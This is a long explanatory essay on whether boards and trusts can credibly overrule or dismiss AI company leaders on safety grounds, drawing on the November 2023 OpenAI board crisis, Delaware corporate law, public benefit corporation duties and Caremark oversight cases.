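# When boards and other oversight bodies can credibly intervene against an AI company's leadership on safety grounds

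## Who oversees an AI company, and what happened at OpenAI in November 2023

Some companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have given a board, trust or committee the power to overrule or dismiss their leaders on safety grounds. The best-known use of such a power was at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board, which had to put a public mission ahead of investors' interests, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days, the company had agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving. The board had used its greatest power, and its decision was reversed without any court or regulator intervening.

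The question now also applies to Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, which became a publicly traded company in November 2026 with an independent trust that can appoint most of its directors. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asked who at such a company "actually gets to say no" when commercial interests and safety conflict.

An oversight body is a board, trust or committee with formal power over a company's leaders or its decisions. An intervention is any use of that power against the leaders' wishes, from requesting documents to dismissing a leader. Authority is the legal power to make a decision. A decision has legitimacy if it was rightly made, which people judge by the reasons for it and the procedure behind it. Practical power is the ability to keep a decision in force when employees, investors or business partners resist. OpenAI's directors had authority in November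 2023, and the law firm that later reviewed the events found that they had acted within their discretion. But they lacked practical power, and people still argue about the legitimacy of what they did. An intervention is credible if it is lawful, others can assess the reasons for it, and it is likely to survive resistance.

### What a board does

A corporation's board of directors holds the highest authority inside the company, but it usually meets only a few times a year, and most directors have other jobs. The chief executive works full time, runs the company day to day, hires the senior staff and settles most questions about what the company builds and sells. In Delaware, where most American corporations are incorporated, the board appoints and removes the officers unless the company's bylaws provide for another method, according to a guide for founders on JD Supra. Many companies limit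 the board's power by requiring shareholders' consent for certain steps, such as a sale of the whole business.

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told a jury in May 2026 that a nonprofit's board oversees the officers and employees and leaves the managing to them (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). He was an expert witness in the lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused its leaders of abandoning its charitable mission. Schizer said that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is among a board's most important tasks, and that directors may properly dismiss a chief executive if they conclude that person is not advancing the mission. Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, which is a reason for caution about his criticisms of OpenAI. But his description of a board's job is conventional, and OpenAI's lawyer spent much of the cross-examination on other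 things, such as his lack of technical knowledge and the size of the nonprofit's fortune.

### Ordinary companies, nonprofits and public benefit corporations

The kind of company determines whom its directors serve and who can remove them. Shareholders own an ordinary company, elect its directors and can vote them out. The directors owe the corporation a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act with care and loyalty on its behalf.

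Investors usually oversee a startup even more closely. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes the standard arrangement, in which a venture capital firm buys preferred shares with special rights in a young company and takes a board seat to protect its money. A group of such firms often holds most of the votes and, through the board, influences who runs the company. Directors who dismissed a successful founder against these investors' wishes could expect to lose their own seats.

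A nonprofit has no owners, so no shareholders can vote to replace its directors. Like a company's directors, they owe the organization care and loyalty, but they also owe fidelity to its mission. If a nonprofit owns a business, the nonprofit's directors have authority over the managers of that business and can direct it to serve the mission, even when that costs money.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company with shareholders, but its directors must balance the shareholders' interests, the interests of the people the company affects, and a stated public benefit. Anthropic is a PBC. OpenAI's commercial business became one in October 2025, under the control of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, which holds 26% of it. A duty to balance is weaker than a duty to put the mission first. While OpenAI was planning the change, the campaign Not For Private Gain objected that the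 PBC's directors would have no fiduciary duty to advance the charitable mission over investors' interests. The directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023, before the change, were on the board of a nonprofit.

### From asking questions to dismissing the chief executive

An oversight body can intervene in several ways short of dismissing anyone. The mildest is to demand information, which matters because part-time directors know mostly what managers choose to tell them. Tasha McCauley, one of the four directors who voted to remove Altman, testified that OpenAI's arrangements depended on the leadership keeping the board informed, according to The Mendocino Voice. Directors can also seek information without going through the chief executive. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* from October 2025, OpenAI's independent directors asked Sutskever, the company's chief scientist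 and himself a director, in 2023 for screenshots to support his complaints about Altman.

In a review, the oversight body pays outsiders, often a law firm, to interview people and read documents, so that it can act on firmer evidence than its own impressions. OpenAI's board hired WilmerHale to conduct one in December 2023, when the crisis was already over.

The body may also attach conditions to a project, such as more tests or stronger safeguards before a new AI model is released. If conditions are not enough, it can halt the release. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the nonprofit's board, now has explicit authority to do both under a memorandum with California's attorney general. Stokel-Walker reports that the SSC can stop a release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. If the SSC does not step in, OpenAI's internal rules leave it to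 the chief executive, or someone designated in his place, to decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

Replacing directors is a stronger measure because it changes who makes every later decision. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body designed for five trustees with no financial interest in the company, can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. The OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove every director of OpenAI's commercial company.

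Dismissing the chief executive is a board's last option. Managers can hand over documents the board demands in an afternoon, and halting a release leaves everyone in their jobs. After a dismissal, however, the board needs a successor who will take the job, staff who will work for that successor, and partners who will keep supplying money and computers, and any of them can refuse.

### How OpenAI was built in 2023

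OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In 2019 it restructured so that it could raise capital for the enormous computing power this research requires.

The nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., stayed at the top. It wholly owned a management company that governed the for-profit business, and Microsoft held a minority stake in the operating company at the bottom of the chain. Investors and employees could earn returns only up to a limit, so OpenAI called the business a "capped-profit" company. For investors, the limit was a multiple of what they had put in (Robison, 2023, *Sam Altman is out as OpenAI CEO*). Any returns above the cap belonged to the nonprofit.

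Microsoft had committed about $13 billion, much of it as computing services, but it had no seat on the board, which Fan and Nguyen note was unusual for a lead investor. It did take part in a joint safety board that reviewed systems before release. Microsoft had no claim on AGI, and the nonprofit's directors alone would decide when OpenAI had reached it. Neither Microsoft nor any other investor could vote the directors out, a difference from ordinary companies that Fortune (2023) stressed during the crisis. The independent directors held no shares, and Altman held none directly. McCauley testified that she had joined in 2018 believing that the organisation was "structured to resist pressure from investors".

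In November 2023 the board had six members. The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say* lists three co-founders: Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and board chair. The other three were independent. Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora, McCauley was a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre.

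OpenAI's January 2016 bylaws let a majority of the directors add or remove board members by written consent, without holding a formal meeting or warning the person concerned.

The investor Reid Hoffman, the technology executive Shivon Zilis and the former congressman Will Hurd had left the board earlier in the year, and nobody had replaced them. Their departures reduced the board from nine members to six, and the votes needed for a majority from five to four. Sutskever and the three independent directors had exactly four votes between them. Sutskever testified that he had thought about Altman's removal for at least a year but had not considered it feasible until the departures.

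### The five days

On Thursday 16 November, the four directors signed a document that ended Altman's employment and named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) describes it, since it became public as a trial exhibit. Altman did not know about the document and spent part of the day on stage at an international summit of chief executives in San Francisco.

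At noon on Friday 17 November, Altman joined a video call with the whole board except Brockman, and Sutskever told him that he was being fired. Shortly afterwards, Brockman learned in a separate call that he had lost his board seat. *OpenAI’s ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman* (O'Brien, 2023) reported this sequence from a post by Brockman that evening. After the calls, OpenAI (2023) announced the change on its website. The board said that Altman had not been candid with it, that Murati would take over immediately while it searched for a permanent successor, and that Brockman would give up the chair but stay with the company.

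Microsoft learned of the dismissal about a minute before the public did, according to Axios' *Sam Altman returns to OpenAI's board* (2024). Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, confirmed at the trial that he had not known beforehand and said a director should have called him, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. That Friday he said publicly that Microsoft remained committed to the partnership and to Murati. Microsoft's shares fell 1.7%, a loss of nearly $47 billion in market value. Within hours Brockman resigned from OpenAI altogether, and three senior researchers, Jakub Pachocki, Aleksander Mądry and Szymon Sidor, followed him.

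On Saturday 18 November, news outlets reported that the board, under pressure from investors and employees, wanted Altman and Brockman back. Sutskever testified that on Saturday or Sunday the directors also held a call with Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over running OpenAI. He did not know which side had approached the other first. He opposed the idea and remembered the other directors being much more favourable to it. Anthropic's leaders raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost immediately.

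On Sunday 19 November, Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Nadella as mediator. D'Angelo tried to find a new board that all sides would accept. Altman and Murati exchanged 78 messages over fourteen hours from early that evening. In one, Altman wrote that he and Nadella had told D'Angelo his proposal did not work and that they needed to prepare a "plan b". Murati reported that the directors were convinced of their decision and wanted a new chief executive, someone other than her, in place that night.

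The board chose Emmett Shear, the former head of Amazon's video streaming service Twitch. He was OpenAI's third chief executive since Friday morning. Murati returned to her post as chief technology officer. In a statement that day, the board stood by its dismissal of Altman.

On Monday 20 November, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group there. That day, most of OpenAI's staff signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which they said had assured them of jobs, unless the directors reinstated the two men and resigned. They also wanted two new lead independent directors and proposed Hurd and Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter. Counts of the signatures differ, partly because people kept signing. Fan and Nguyen give nearly 670 of 700 employees, Fortune gives more than 700 of roughly 750, and Field gives a final count of more than 750. By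 either of the first two counts, more than nine in ten employees had signed.

Murati's name came first. Sutskever, one of the four board members who had dismissed Altman, also signed, so he was now asking his own board to resign. That morning Murati texted Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, that they were "close to having the board resign".

Shortly after ten on the evening of Tuesday 21 November in California, OpenAI posted that it had reached an agreement in principle for Altman to return as chief executive. It was already Wednesday on the east coast, so some accounts date the reinstatement to 22 November. Brockman returned as president. Gordon (2023) reported that night, in *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO*, that Taylor would chair a new initial board with Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo, the only old director to keep a seat. Toner, McCauley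 and Sutskever left the board. In concessions to the old directors, neither Altman nor Brockman regained a seat, and Altman accepted an investigation into the events. The dismissal had lasted about four days and ten hours, from the noon call on Friday to the post on Tuesday evening.

### The new board

The agreement took another week to put into effect. On 29 November OpenAI confirmed Altman's reinstatement and the three-member board (Metz, 2023, *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI’s CEO*). In messages OpenAI published that day, Altman told staff that the company had not lost a single employee or customer, and he welcomed back the three researchers who had resigned on the first evening. Sutskever's future role was still under discussion. Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat on the board, more than it had before the crisis. It gave up the seat in July 2024, while competition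 authorities were examining its ties to OpenAI.

Taylor and Summers formed the committee overseeing the promised review and chose WilmerHale to carry it out. When the firm finished in March 2024, OpenAI said the board had full confidence in Altman and Brockman. The committee recommended that the board endorse the November decision to rehire them.

On 8 March OpenAI (2024) announced that Altman would rejoin the board. Three new directors joined with him: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, the chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart. The board now had seven members. Only Altman and D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss him as chief executive, had also been on the board on the morning of 17 November 2023.

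## What the law allows and requires a board to do

Altman never challenged his dismissal in court and would probably have lost if he had. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and Delaware law gives a board wide power over the people who run the company.

### The power to dismiss

Section 141(a) of the Delaware Code's *Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers* puts a corporation's business under the direction of its board, unless the certificate of incorporation, the company's founding document, provides otherwise. Under Section 142(b), officers such as the chief executive serve for a term set by the bylaws or the board, but they can resign or be removed earlier. Neither section requires "cause" (serious fault such as fraud or neglect) for removal, so a board can normally dismiss a chief executive simply because it has lost confidence in them. The chief executive's contract may entitle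 them to severance pay, but this doesn't make the dismissal invalid.

Shareholders cannot easily give themselves the power to remove officers. John Gorman, the majority shareholder of Westech, changed its bylaws so that shareholders as well as the board could remove any officer "with or without cause". In 2015 the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears the state's corporate disputes, struck down the change because it would let shareholders make business decisions that belong to the board, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Gorman v. Salamone*. The certificate of incorporation can give shareholders this power, as Hodgson Russ' *Gorman v. Salamone* notes. The certificate is therefore the first place to check whether an AI company's board can dismiss its chief executive.

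Removing a fellow director is harder than dismissing a chief executive. Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation* explains that in a company with shareholders, only the shareholders can remove a director, so a chief executive dismissed by the board can remain a director. Section 141(j) lets corporations without shareholders, such as OpenAI's nonprofit, depart from the usual rules in their certificates of incorporation. OpenAI's bylaws gave a majority of directors the power to remove the others, which allowed four directors to remove both Altman and Brockman from the board.

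A judge reviewing a dismissal would start with the business judgment rule. Under this rule, courts do not second-guess business decisions that directors make with care and without conflicts of interest, according to the Harvard Law Review chapter *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*. The judge examines how the directors reached their decision, not whether it was wise. Section 141(e) also protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's own officers and employees.

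OpenAI's directors relied on Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, when they dismissed Sam Altman. Sutskever later testified that most or all of the screenshots he gave them came from Mira Murati, and that he had not checked several of her claims with the people concerned. That weakens the case for the dismissal, but it does not make the directors' reliance on him unlawful. The three independent directors also held no shares, so a challenger would have had to find another conflict of interest.

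Atkins (2026), in *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say*, reported testimony from the 2026 trial that the board had followed bad legal advice when it dismissed Altman. Experts told her that poor governance was the more likely explanation. They were criticizing how the directors used their power, and a board can use its power badly even when its authority is not in doubt.

### Whom directors serve, and who can sue them

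Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation must try to maximize its long-term value for shareholders. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) summarizes rulings that allow directors to consider employees, customers or the public only as a means to that end. A board could still halt a dangerous product because an accident would bring lawsuits and drive customers away, and under the business judgment rule a court would rarely question that reasoning.

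Shareholders enforce the duty by voting directors out or by bringing a derivative suit, in which they sue on the corporation's behalf. Because courts are so deferential to directors, one who halts a profitable product is at greater risk of being voted out than of being held liable.

Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) must balance shareholders' interests with those of the people affected by the company and the public benefit, but outsiders cannot enforce this duty. Section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations* requires the balancing but excludes any duty to the people it is meant to benefit. Someone harmed by a PBC's AI model might have other claims against the company, but could not sue its directors for balancing these interests badly.

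Under Section 367, only shareholders who together hold at least 2% of the company's shares can bring that claim. If the shares trade on a national exchange, the threshold is 2% or $2 million of stock, whichever is less. In May 2026 OpenAI's lawyer cited an estimate of $200 billion for the nonprofit's stake, according to The Mendocino Voice. If that stake was 26% of the commercial company, 2% of the company was worth about $15 billion. If the company listed its shares on a national exchange, shareholders with a combined $2 million of stock could sue.

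Section 365(b) gives directors of a public benefit corporation a strong defence if they are sued. It treats a director as having satisfied the duty to balance if the decision was informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's shares does not by itself make a director interested.

Delaware's courts first applied these rules in a written decision on 29 July 2026, in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*. The case concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students. It was running short of cash, and two of its lenders offered a rescue that could raise their stake in the company from about 25% to nearly 85%. They could convert debt into shares at $2.25 each, compared with a 2021 valuation of $15.50 a share. A committee of independent directors approved the deal, and other shareholders sued.

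In an ordinary company, directors who sell control must seek the best price reasonably available. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that this rule cannot apply to a PBC, because its directors must weigh more than price, and he dismissed the suit. Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) explains that the plaintiffs needed to allege that the committee had failed to inform itself about all three interests. They had challenged only its search for a better financial offer.

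Cook was ruling on a financing deal, so we can only infer how the decision would apply to the dismissal of a chief executive. But a PBC board that acted on safety grounds could rely on the same section, provided its directors had no conflicts and could show that they had considered the shareholders, the people affected and the public benefit. Cooley advises boards to record this in their minutes at the time. The section would also protect directors who considered the same interests and kept the chief executive, so it allows a board to intervene for safety but doesn't require it to.

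Anthropic's LTBT gives trustees power over the directors, so someone has to hold the trustees to their purpose. Anthropic's legal advisers have said that the company can sue them, and so can groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that shareholders may sue trustees who harm the company but have little reason to sue trustees who allow an unsafe but profitable strategy.

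Directors of a nonprofit owe their duties to its charitable purposes, so they have the clearest legal right to put safety ahead of money. The same chapter notes that usually only other directors and the state attorney general can go to court to enforce those duties. Employees and members of the public generally cannot, even when the mission affects them. After three of the four directors who had dismissed Altman left OpenAI's board, the attorneys general were the obvious people to hold their successors to the mission. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reached agreements with OpenAI in 2025.

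### The duty to find out

Directors must also make an honest effort to learn about the serious risks their company runs. This duty of oversight is named after *Caremark*, a 1996 Delaware case. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court held that a plaintiff must prove that the directors either "utterly failed" to set up any system of reporting or controls, or had one and consciously failed to monitor it. In either case, the plaintiff must also show that the directors knew they were not doing their duty, so carelessness is not enough.

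The business judgment rule does not apply when a board fails to act, because it covers only decisions, as H2O's *Marchand v. Barnhill (Del. 2019)*, an open legal casebook, explains. *Caremark* covers failures to act, but its standard is so forgiving to directors that Delaware courts dismissed every such claim for many years. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) repeats a well-known description of *Caremark* as "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law".

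*Marchand v. Barnhill* made the claim look winnable. Ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries, contaminated with listeria bacteria, made many people ill and killed three. The company recalled all its products, and a shareholder sued the directors. According to the complaint, as described in Food Safety News' *The Blue Bell Ice Cream Listeria Outbreak and Its Fallout* (2019), the board had no food safety committee and no regular process requiring managers to keep it informed. Managers had received tests showing listeria in some plants, but the board's minutes recorded no discussion of them.

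The Court of Chancery dismissed the case because Blue Bell had some food safety controls and, in the court's view, the plaintiff was really complaining that they had worked badly. In June 2019 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed. It left directors wide discretion over the design of an oversight system but held that they must at least try to put a reasonable one in place at board level (Atkins and Lockwood 2019, *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill*). Blue Bell's compliance with some food regulations did not show that its directors had done this. However, the ruling only allowed the suit to continue. The judges assumed that the plaintiff's allegations were true and did not find the directors liable.

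The court in the Blue Bell case also examined the directors' personal ties. A shareholder who wants to sue on a company's behalf must normally ask the board to bring the case first, unless too few of its members are independent. One Blue Bell director had spent 28 years at the company. The founding family had advanced his career and led a campaign that raised more than $450,000 for a college, which named a building after the director. The court concluded that he could not decide impartially whether to sue a member of that family. A director who owed their career to an AI company's founder could face the same objection.

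Delaware judges have since taken the doctrine further. One let a similar claim proceed against Boeing's directors over aircraft safety (summarized in The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty*, 2026). Another found a substantial likelihood of liability at the drug distributor AmerisourceBergen. Its board had ignored years of warnings, including a Justice Department subpoena, about an illegal business in repackaged cancer drugs. In a case against McDonald's, a judge extended the duty to officers, who must report serious warnings in their own field to the board. At an AI company, a head of research who withheld alarming test results from the directors could be personally liable.

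### Whether ignored AI warnings would count

If a chief scientist tells the board in writing that managers are skipping safety reviews and the directors do nothing, they cannot claim that they were never warned. If the company makes only AI systems, a court might well regard their safety as central to the business. *Marchand v. Barnhill’s Impact on the Duty of Oversight* says it mattered to the court that Blue Bell had a single line of business and was heavily regulated. An AI developer may also have a single line of business, but AI is much less heavily regulated than food.

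That gap could defeat the claim. In 2020 hackers used software updates from SolarWinds to enter the networks of thousands of its customers. Shareholders sued the directors for neglecting cybersecurity, and lost. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* takes the case to mean that directors are not liable for overlooking an ordinary business risk unless they ignored warnings in bad faith or the company broke the law. The Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics' *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management* reads the same case more favorably to plaintiffs. It suggests that a risk might support a claim without any binding law if the company depends heavily on the technology, the danger is widespread, and voluntary standards point to a duty to act. The first reading is the safer guide to what a court would do, since the plaintiffs lost.

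California has since made the legal argument easier. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to publish a plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, and to send the state regular summaries of their assessments. A board that learned its company was violating the act and let the violation continue would resemble the AmerisourceBergen board more than the SolarWinds one. To prove bad faith, a plaintiff would still need minutes, memos or testimony showing what the directors knew.

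AI can make that evidence harder to interpret, because companies increasingly use it to decide which complaints and anomalies people see. Directors cannot consciously ignore a warning that never reached them. But Matera (2026) argues in *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that signs of a failing monitoring system are themselves warnings. If automated alerts fall while whistleblower complaints rise, a board that asks no questions may be acting in bad faith.

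Ignored AI warnings could meet the *Caremark* standard if they were specific, reached the directors and concerned a legal obligation. No such case had been brought when Stanford Law School published its analysis. *Caremark* trials of any kind are rare. Meta shareholders took an $8 billion claim to trial in July 2025, perhaps the first such trial involving a director of a public company, according to a post on Columbia Law School's corporate law blog. The suits against Blue Bell, Boeing and AmerisourceBergen all followed deaths or large penalties. A warning that came before any harm would give shareholders little to sue over, and a nonprofit has no shareholders. The duty gives directors a strong reason to ask questions and record the answers, but it does not require them to dismiss anyone.

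### Schizer's evidence

David Schizer, a law professor who testified for Musk in May 2026, went further than the case law does. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked him to assume, among other things, that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Schizer answered that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He said a board also could not accept a chief executive's failure to give it complete and reliable information.

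His reasoning is persuasive up to a point. A part-time board relies on what managers tell it, so a false statement about a safety review damages its oversight even if nobody gets hurt. But conduct that a board should not tolerate does not always require dismissal. Directors could reprimand the chief executive or insist that safety staff report directly to the board.

The assumed facts were also in dispute. Sutskever, relying on Murati's account, had accused Altman of dishonesty about the review of GPT-4 Turbo, but he admitted in his deposition that he did not know whether the model had gone through it.

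The Mendocino Voice reported that Schizer had earned between $300,000 and $375,000 for his work on the case and had never been an expert witness before. But he had run a nonprofit with more than a thousand employees for three years. During cross-examination, OpenAI's lawyer Randall Jackson asked him whether a lack of money prevented OpenAI from pursuing any part of its mission. Schizer replied that it could have had more money if the board had done its job. That exchange concerned his other criticism, that the nonprofit had given up valuable rights in deals with Microsoft without properly assessing what it received in return, and did little to answer his point about honesty.

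OpenAI later called three experts to rebut his testimony, including Daniel Hemel, a tax lawyer who spoke about the customs of nonprofits with for-profit subsidiaries. Compass Lexecon (2026), a consultancy that worked for OpenAI's side, reported that the jury found Musk had sued too late, so the jury never had to decide which side's experts were right.

### Could destroying the company serve the mission?

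If a nonprofit's directors owe their duty to its mission, they might have to sacrifice the business for it. This possibility came up at OpenAI within days of Altman's dismissal. Sutskever testified that executives told the board the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. He recalled Toner replying with something to the effect that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission, and he thought she had put it even more directly.

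He was recalling the exchange nearly two years later, in answer to OpenAI's lawyer, and OpenAI stood to gain if the old board looked reckless. Even by his account, Toner was responding to the executives' argument, not proposing to wreck the company. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* quotes an unnamed former director as saying that the goal of the dismissal was "to strengthen OpenAI and make it more able to achieve its mission".

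Toner's reported answer assumes first that the mission and the company are separate, and the law supports her on this. OpenAI's nonprofit existed to ensure that AGI would benefit humanity, and its business was a means to that end. If the business began to work against the mission, the board would need a reason other than the business's survival to keep it going.

It is much harder to show that the mission would have been better off without the company in November 2023. Most of the staff were threatening to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. They would have kept building similar systems for a company whose directors answer to shareholders, and the nonprofit would have lost control over their work. A merger with Anthropic might have been better for the mission, but those talks had failed almost as soon as they began.

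The executives' argument also had a weakness, because they could help make their prediction come true. Nobody knows how many employees would have left. If a board assumes that every threat of mass resignation will be carried out, its executives can block their own dismissal. But more than nine in ten employees signed the letter, so the directors could not safely assume they were bluffing.

The directors would also have had to weigh what the charity could lose. Schizer faulted OpenAI's nonprofit for giving up assets without a proper valuation, and the same criticism would apply to directors who let its main asset collapse without working out what the mission would gain. They would also have had to consider milder measures, such as supervising Altman more closely.

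Sutskever said he could imagine "hypothetical extreme circumstances" in which destroying OpenAI would be consistent with its mission, but that his answer at the time was "definitely" no. He did not describe those circumstances. A plausible example would be strong evidence that the company was about to release a catastrophically dangerous system, that only destroying the company would prevent the release, and that the staff would not finish the work elsewhere. When the board fired Altman in November 2023, it said publicly that he had not been candid with it and did not allege any danger of that kind.

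## What counts as a safety ground, and how much evidence it needs

Bret Taylor, who chaired OpenAI's board after the crisis, called the dismissal "simply a breakdown in trust" and said it had not arisen from concerns about product safety, according to OODA Loop (2024). But a board can have a safety reason for acting without having found a dangerous product. If directors cannot believe what the chief executive tells them, they may not know whether the company's products are safe.

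### Four grounds for intervening

The clearest safety ground is a dangerous product. The evidence would be technical, such as tests in which an AI model helped users build a weapon. Other experts could repeat them. The natural response is to hold the product back. Dismissing the chief executive makes sense only if they are determined to release it anyway.

A company may also breach its own safety procedure. This is easier to prove, since the oversight body only has to show that the rules required a review and that managers went ahead without one, not that anyone was in danger. Schizer's objection to a skipped review applied even to a model that proved safe. This is reasonable because a review is worth little if managers can skip it whenever they expect a good result. Still, breaches differ in seriousness, and a chief executive would normally lose their job over a concealed release but not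 over a missed form.

Lack of candour is a safety ground when it keeps the oversight body from learning about dangers or breaches. A lie about a hotel bill might justify dismissing a chief executive, but not on safety grounds. To act on this ground, directors would have to establish what the chief executive told them, what was true, and whether the difference mattered to a decision they had to make.

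A general loss of confidence in the chief executive is the weakest ground. Directors may doubt the chief executive's judgment or think senior staff can no longer work for him or her. Delaware law lets a board dismiss a chief executive for this alone. But outsiders cannot check whether the distrust is justified, and it bears on safety only if the directors can trace it to something the chief executive did or hid.

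### The allegations against Altman

Nobody on the old board has claimed that a dangerous product prompted Altman's dismissal. According to Fortune (2024), Toner rejected speculation that a technical advance had frightened the directors. At the 2026 trial, she described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than a single cause, according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026).

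Several of the incidents concern the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), OpenAI's joint safety board with Microsoft. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book excerpt by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, describes one of them. In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, then the company's most advanced model. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. The misstatement is a matter of candour, but it would also point to a breach of procedure if OpenAI released the other two enhancements without approval.

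Hagey also reported that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the DSB's approval and that Altman had not told the board. According to a 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, McCauley heard about the test from an employee who took her aside as she left a board meeting. In their account, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*, Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. Microsoft broke the rule, and the complaint against Altman is that he did not tell the board.

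The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model, is about what Altman told Murati. She testified that he had wrongly told her that OpenAI's legal team had cleared a model to bypass the DSB, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. Hagey reported that the company's head lawyer denied having said so. In *OpenAI #12*, an earlier post on Hagey's findings, thezvi thought that skipping the review was defensible but that lying about the lawyer's opinion was not. Murati now runs a competing AI company, so her account calls for some caution, but she was testifying under oath about what she was told directly.

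Altman answered these accusations in general terms, testifying that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he had not been trying to deceive the board (Gold, Delouya and Eadicicco, 2026, *‘Are you completely trustworthy?’*).

OpenAI has replied more specifically about the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Toner testified that the directors learned of it from social media and that she was used to the board not being informed, Daily Journal reported. Shivon Zilis, a director at the time, said the board had "voiced extreme concern" that the release happened without any communication with the board, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so she was not a neutral witness, but her account agrees with Toner's.

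In 2024 Taylor and Larry Summers answered that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had already been available for more than eight months. That is a good answer to any suggestion that Altman secretly launched a dangerous new system. It also makes his silence less suspicious, since a manager might not think to warn the board about a research demonstration. But it does not explain why nobody told the directors once a public launch was planned.

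The directors were surprised to learn that Altman personally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which had $175 million to invest in young companies, and his ownership raised a question about conflicts of interest. Altman said that he did not benefit from the fund and owned it temporarily, for tax reasons. At trial he said more broadly that he had fully disclosed his conflicts and stayed out of decisions where appropriate, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Owning an investment fund has no direct connection with safety, but if he concealed his ownership, the directors had one more reason to doubt that he would volunteer awkward facts.

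Senior staff complained mostly about how Altman managed them. Murati testified that he said opposite things to different people, set executives against each other and undermined her in her job. Sutskever said that Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, another senior researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run. Taken alone, these complaints support only a loss of confidence. But according to Hagey, after Murati criticized Altman, he brought the head of human resources to their private meetings until she said she would not share her criticisms with the board. If that is accurate, he was closing off one of the directors' sources of information besides himself.

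In October 2023 Toner published an article that criticized OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Hagey also reports an allegation that Altman told Sutskever that McCauley thought Toner should leave the board over the article, when McCauley had said no such thing. Sutskever testified that he had discussed Toner's removal with Altman and had at one point supported it. Misleading one director about another's opinion to get a third removed would directly attack the board's independence, and thezvi considers it sufficient reason for dismissal by itself.

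### From unreliable information to dismissal

Toner put the directors' reasoning most directly in May 2024. She said that Altman had for years made it very difficult for the board to do its job by withholding information, misrepresenting events at the company and sometimes lying outright. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. The board depends on the chief executive for the information it needs to oversee safety.
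2. The information this chief executive provides is unreliable.
3. The board therefore cannot oversee safety.
4. The board must therefore replace the chief executive.

The first step is mostly right. The directors were part-time and could not inspect models themselves. But they had other sources. Toner found out about the GPT-4 approvals, an employee told McCauley in a corridor about an unapproved test in India, and Sutskever and Murati both brought complaints. All these sources depended on somebody happening to notice a problem and being willing to risk the chief executive's displeasure, so the directors had to wonder what else nobody had mentioned.

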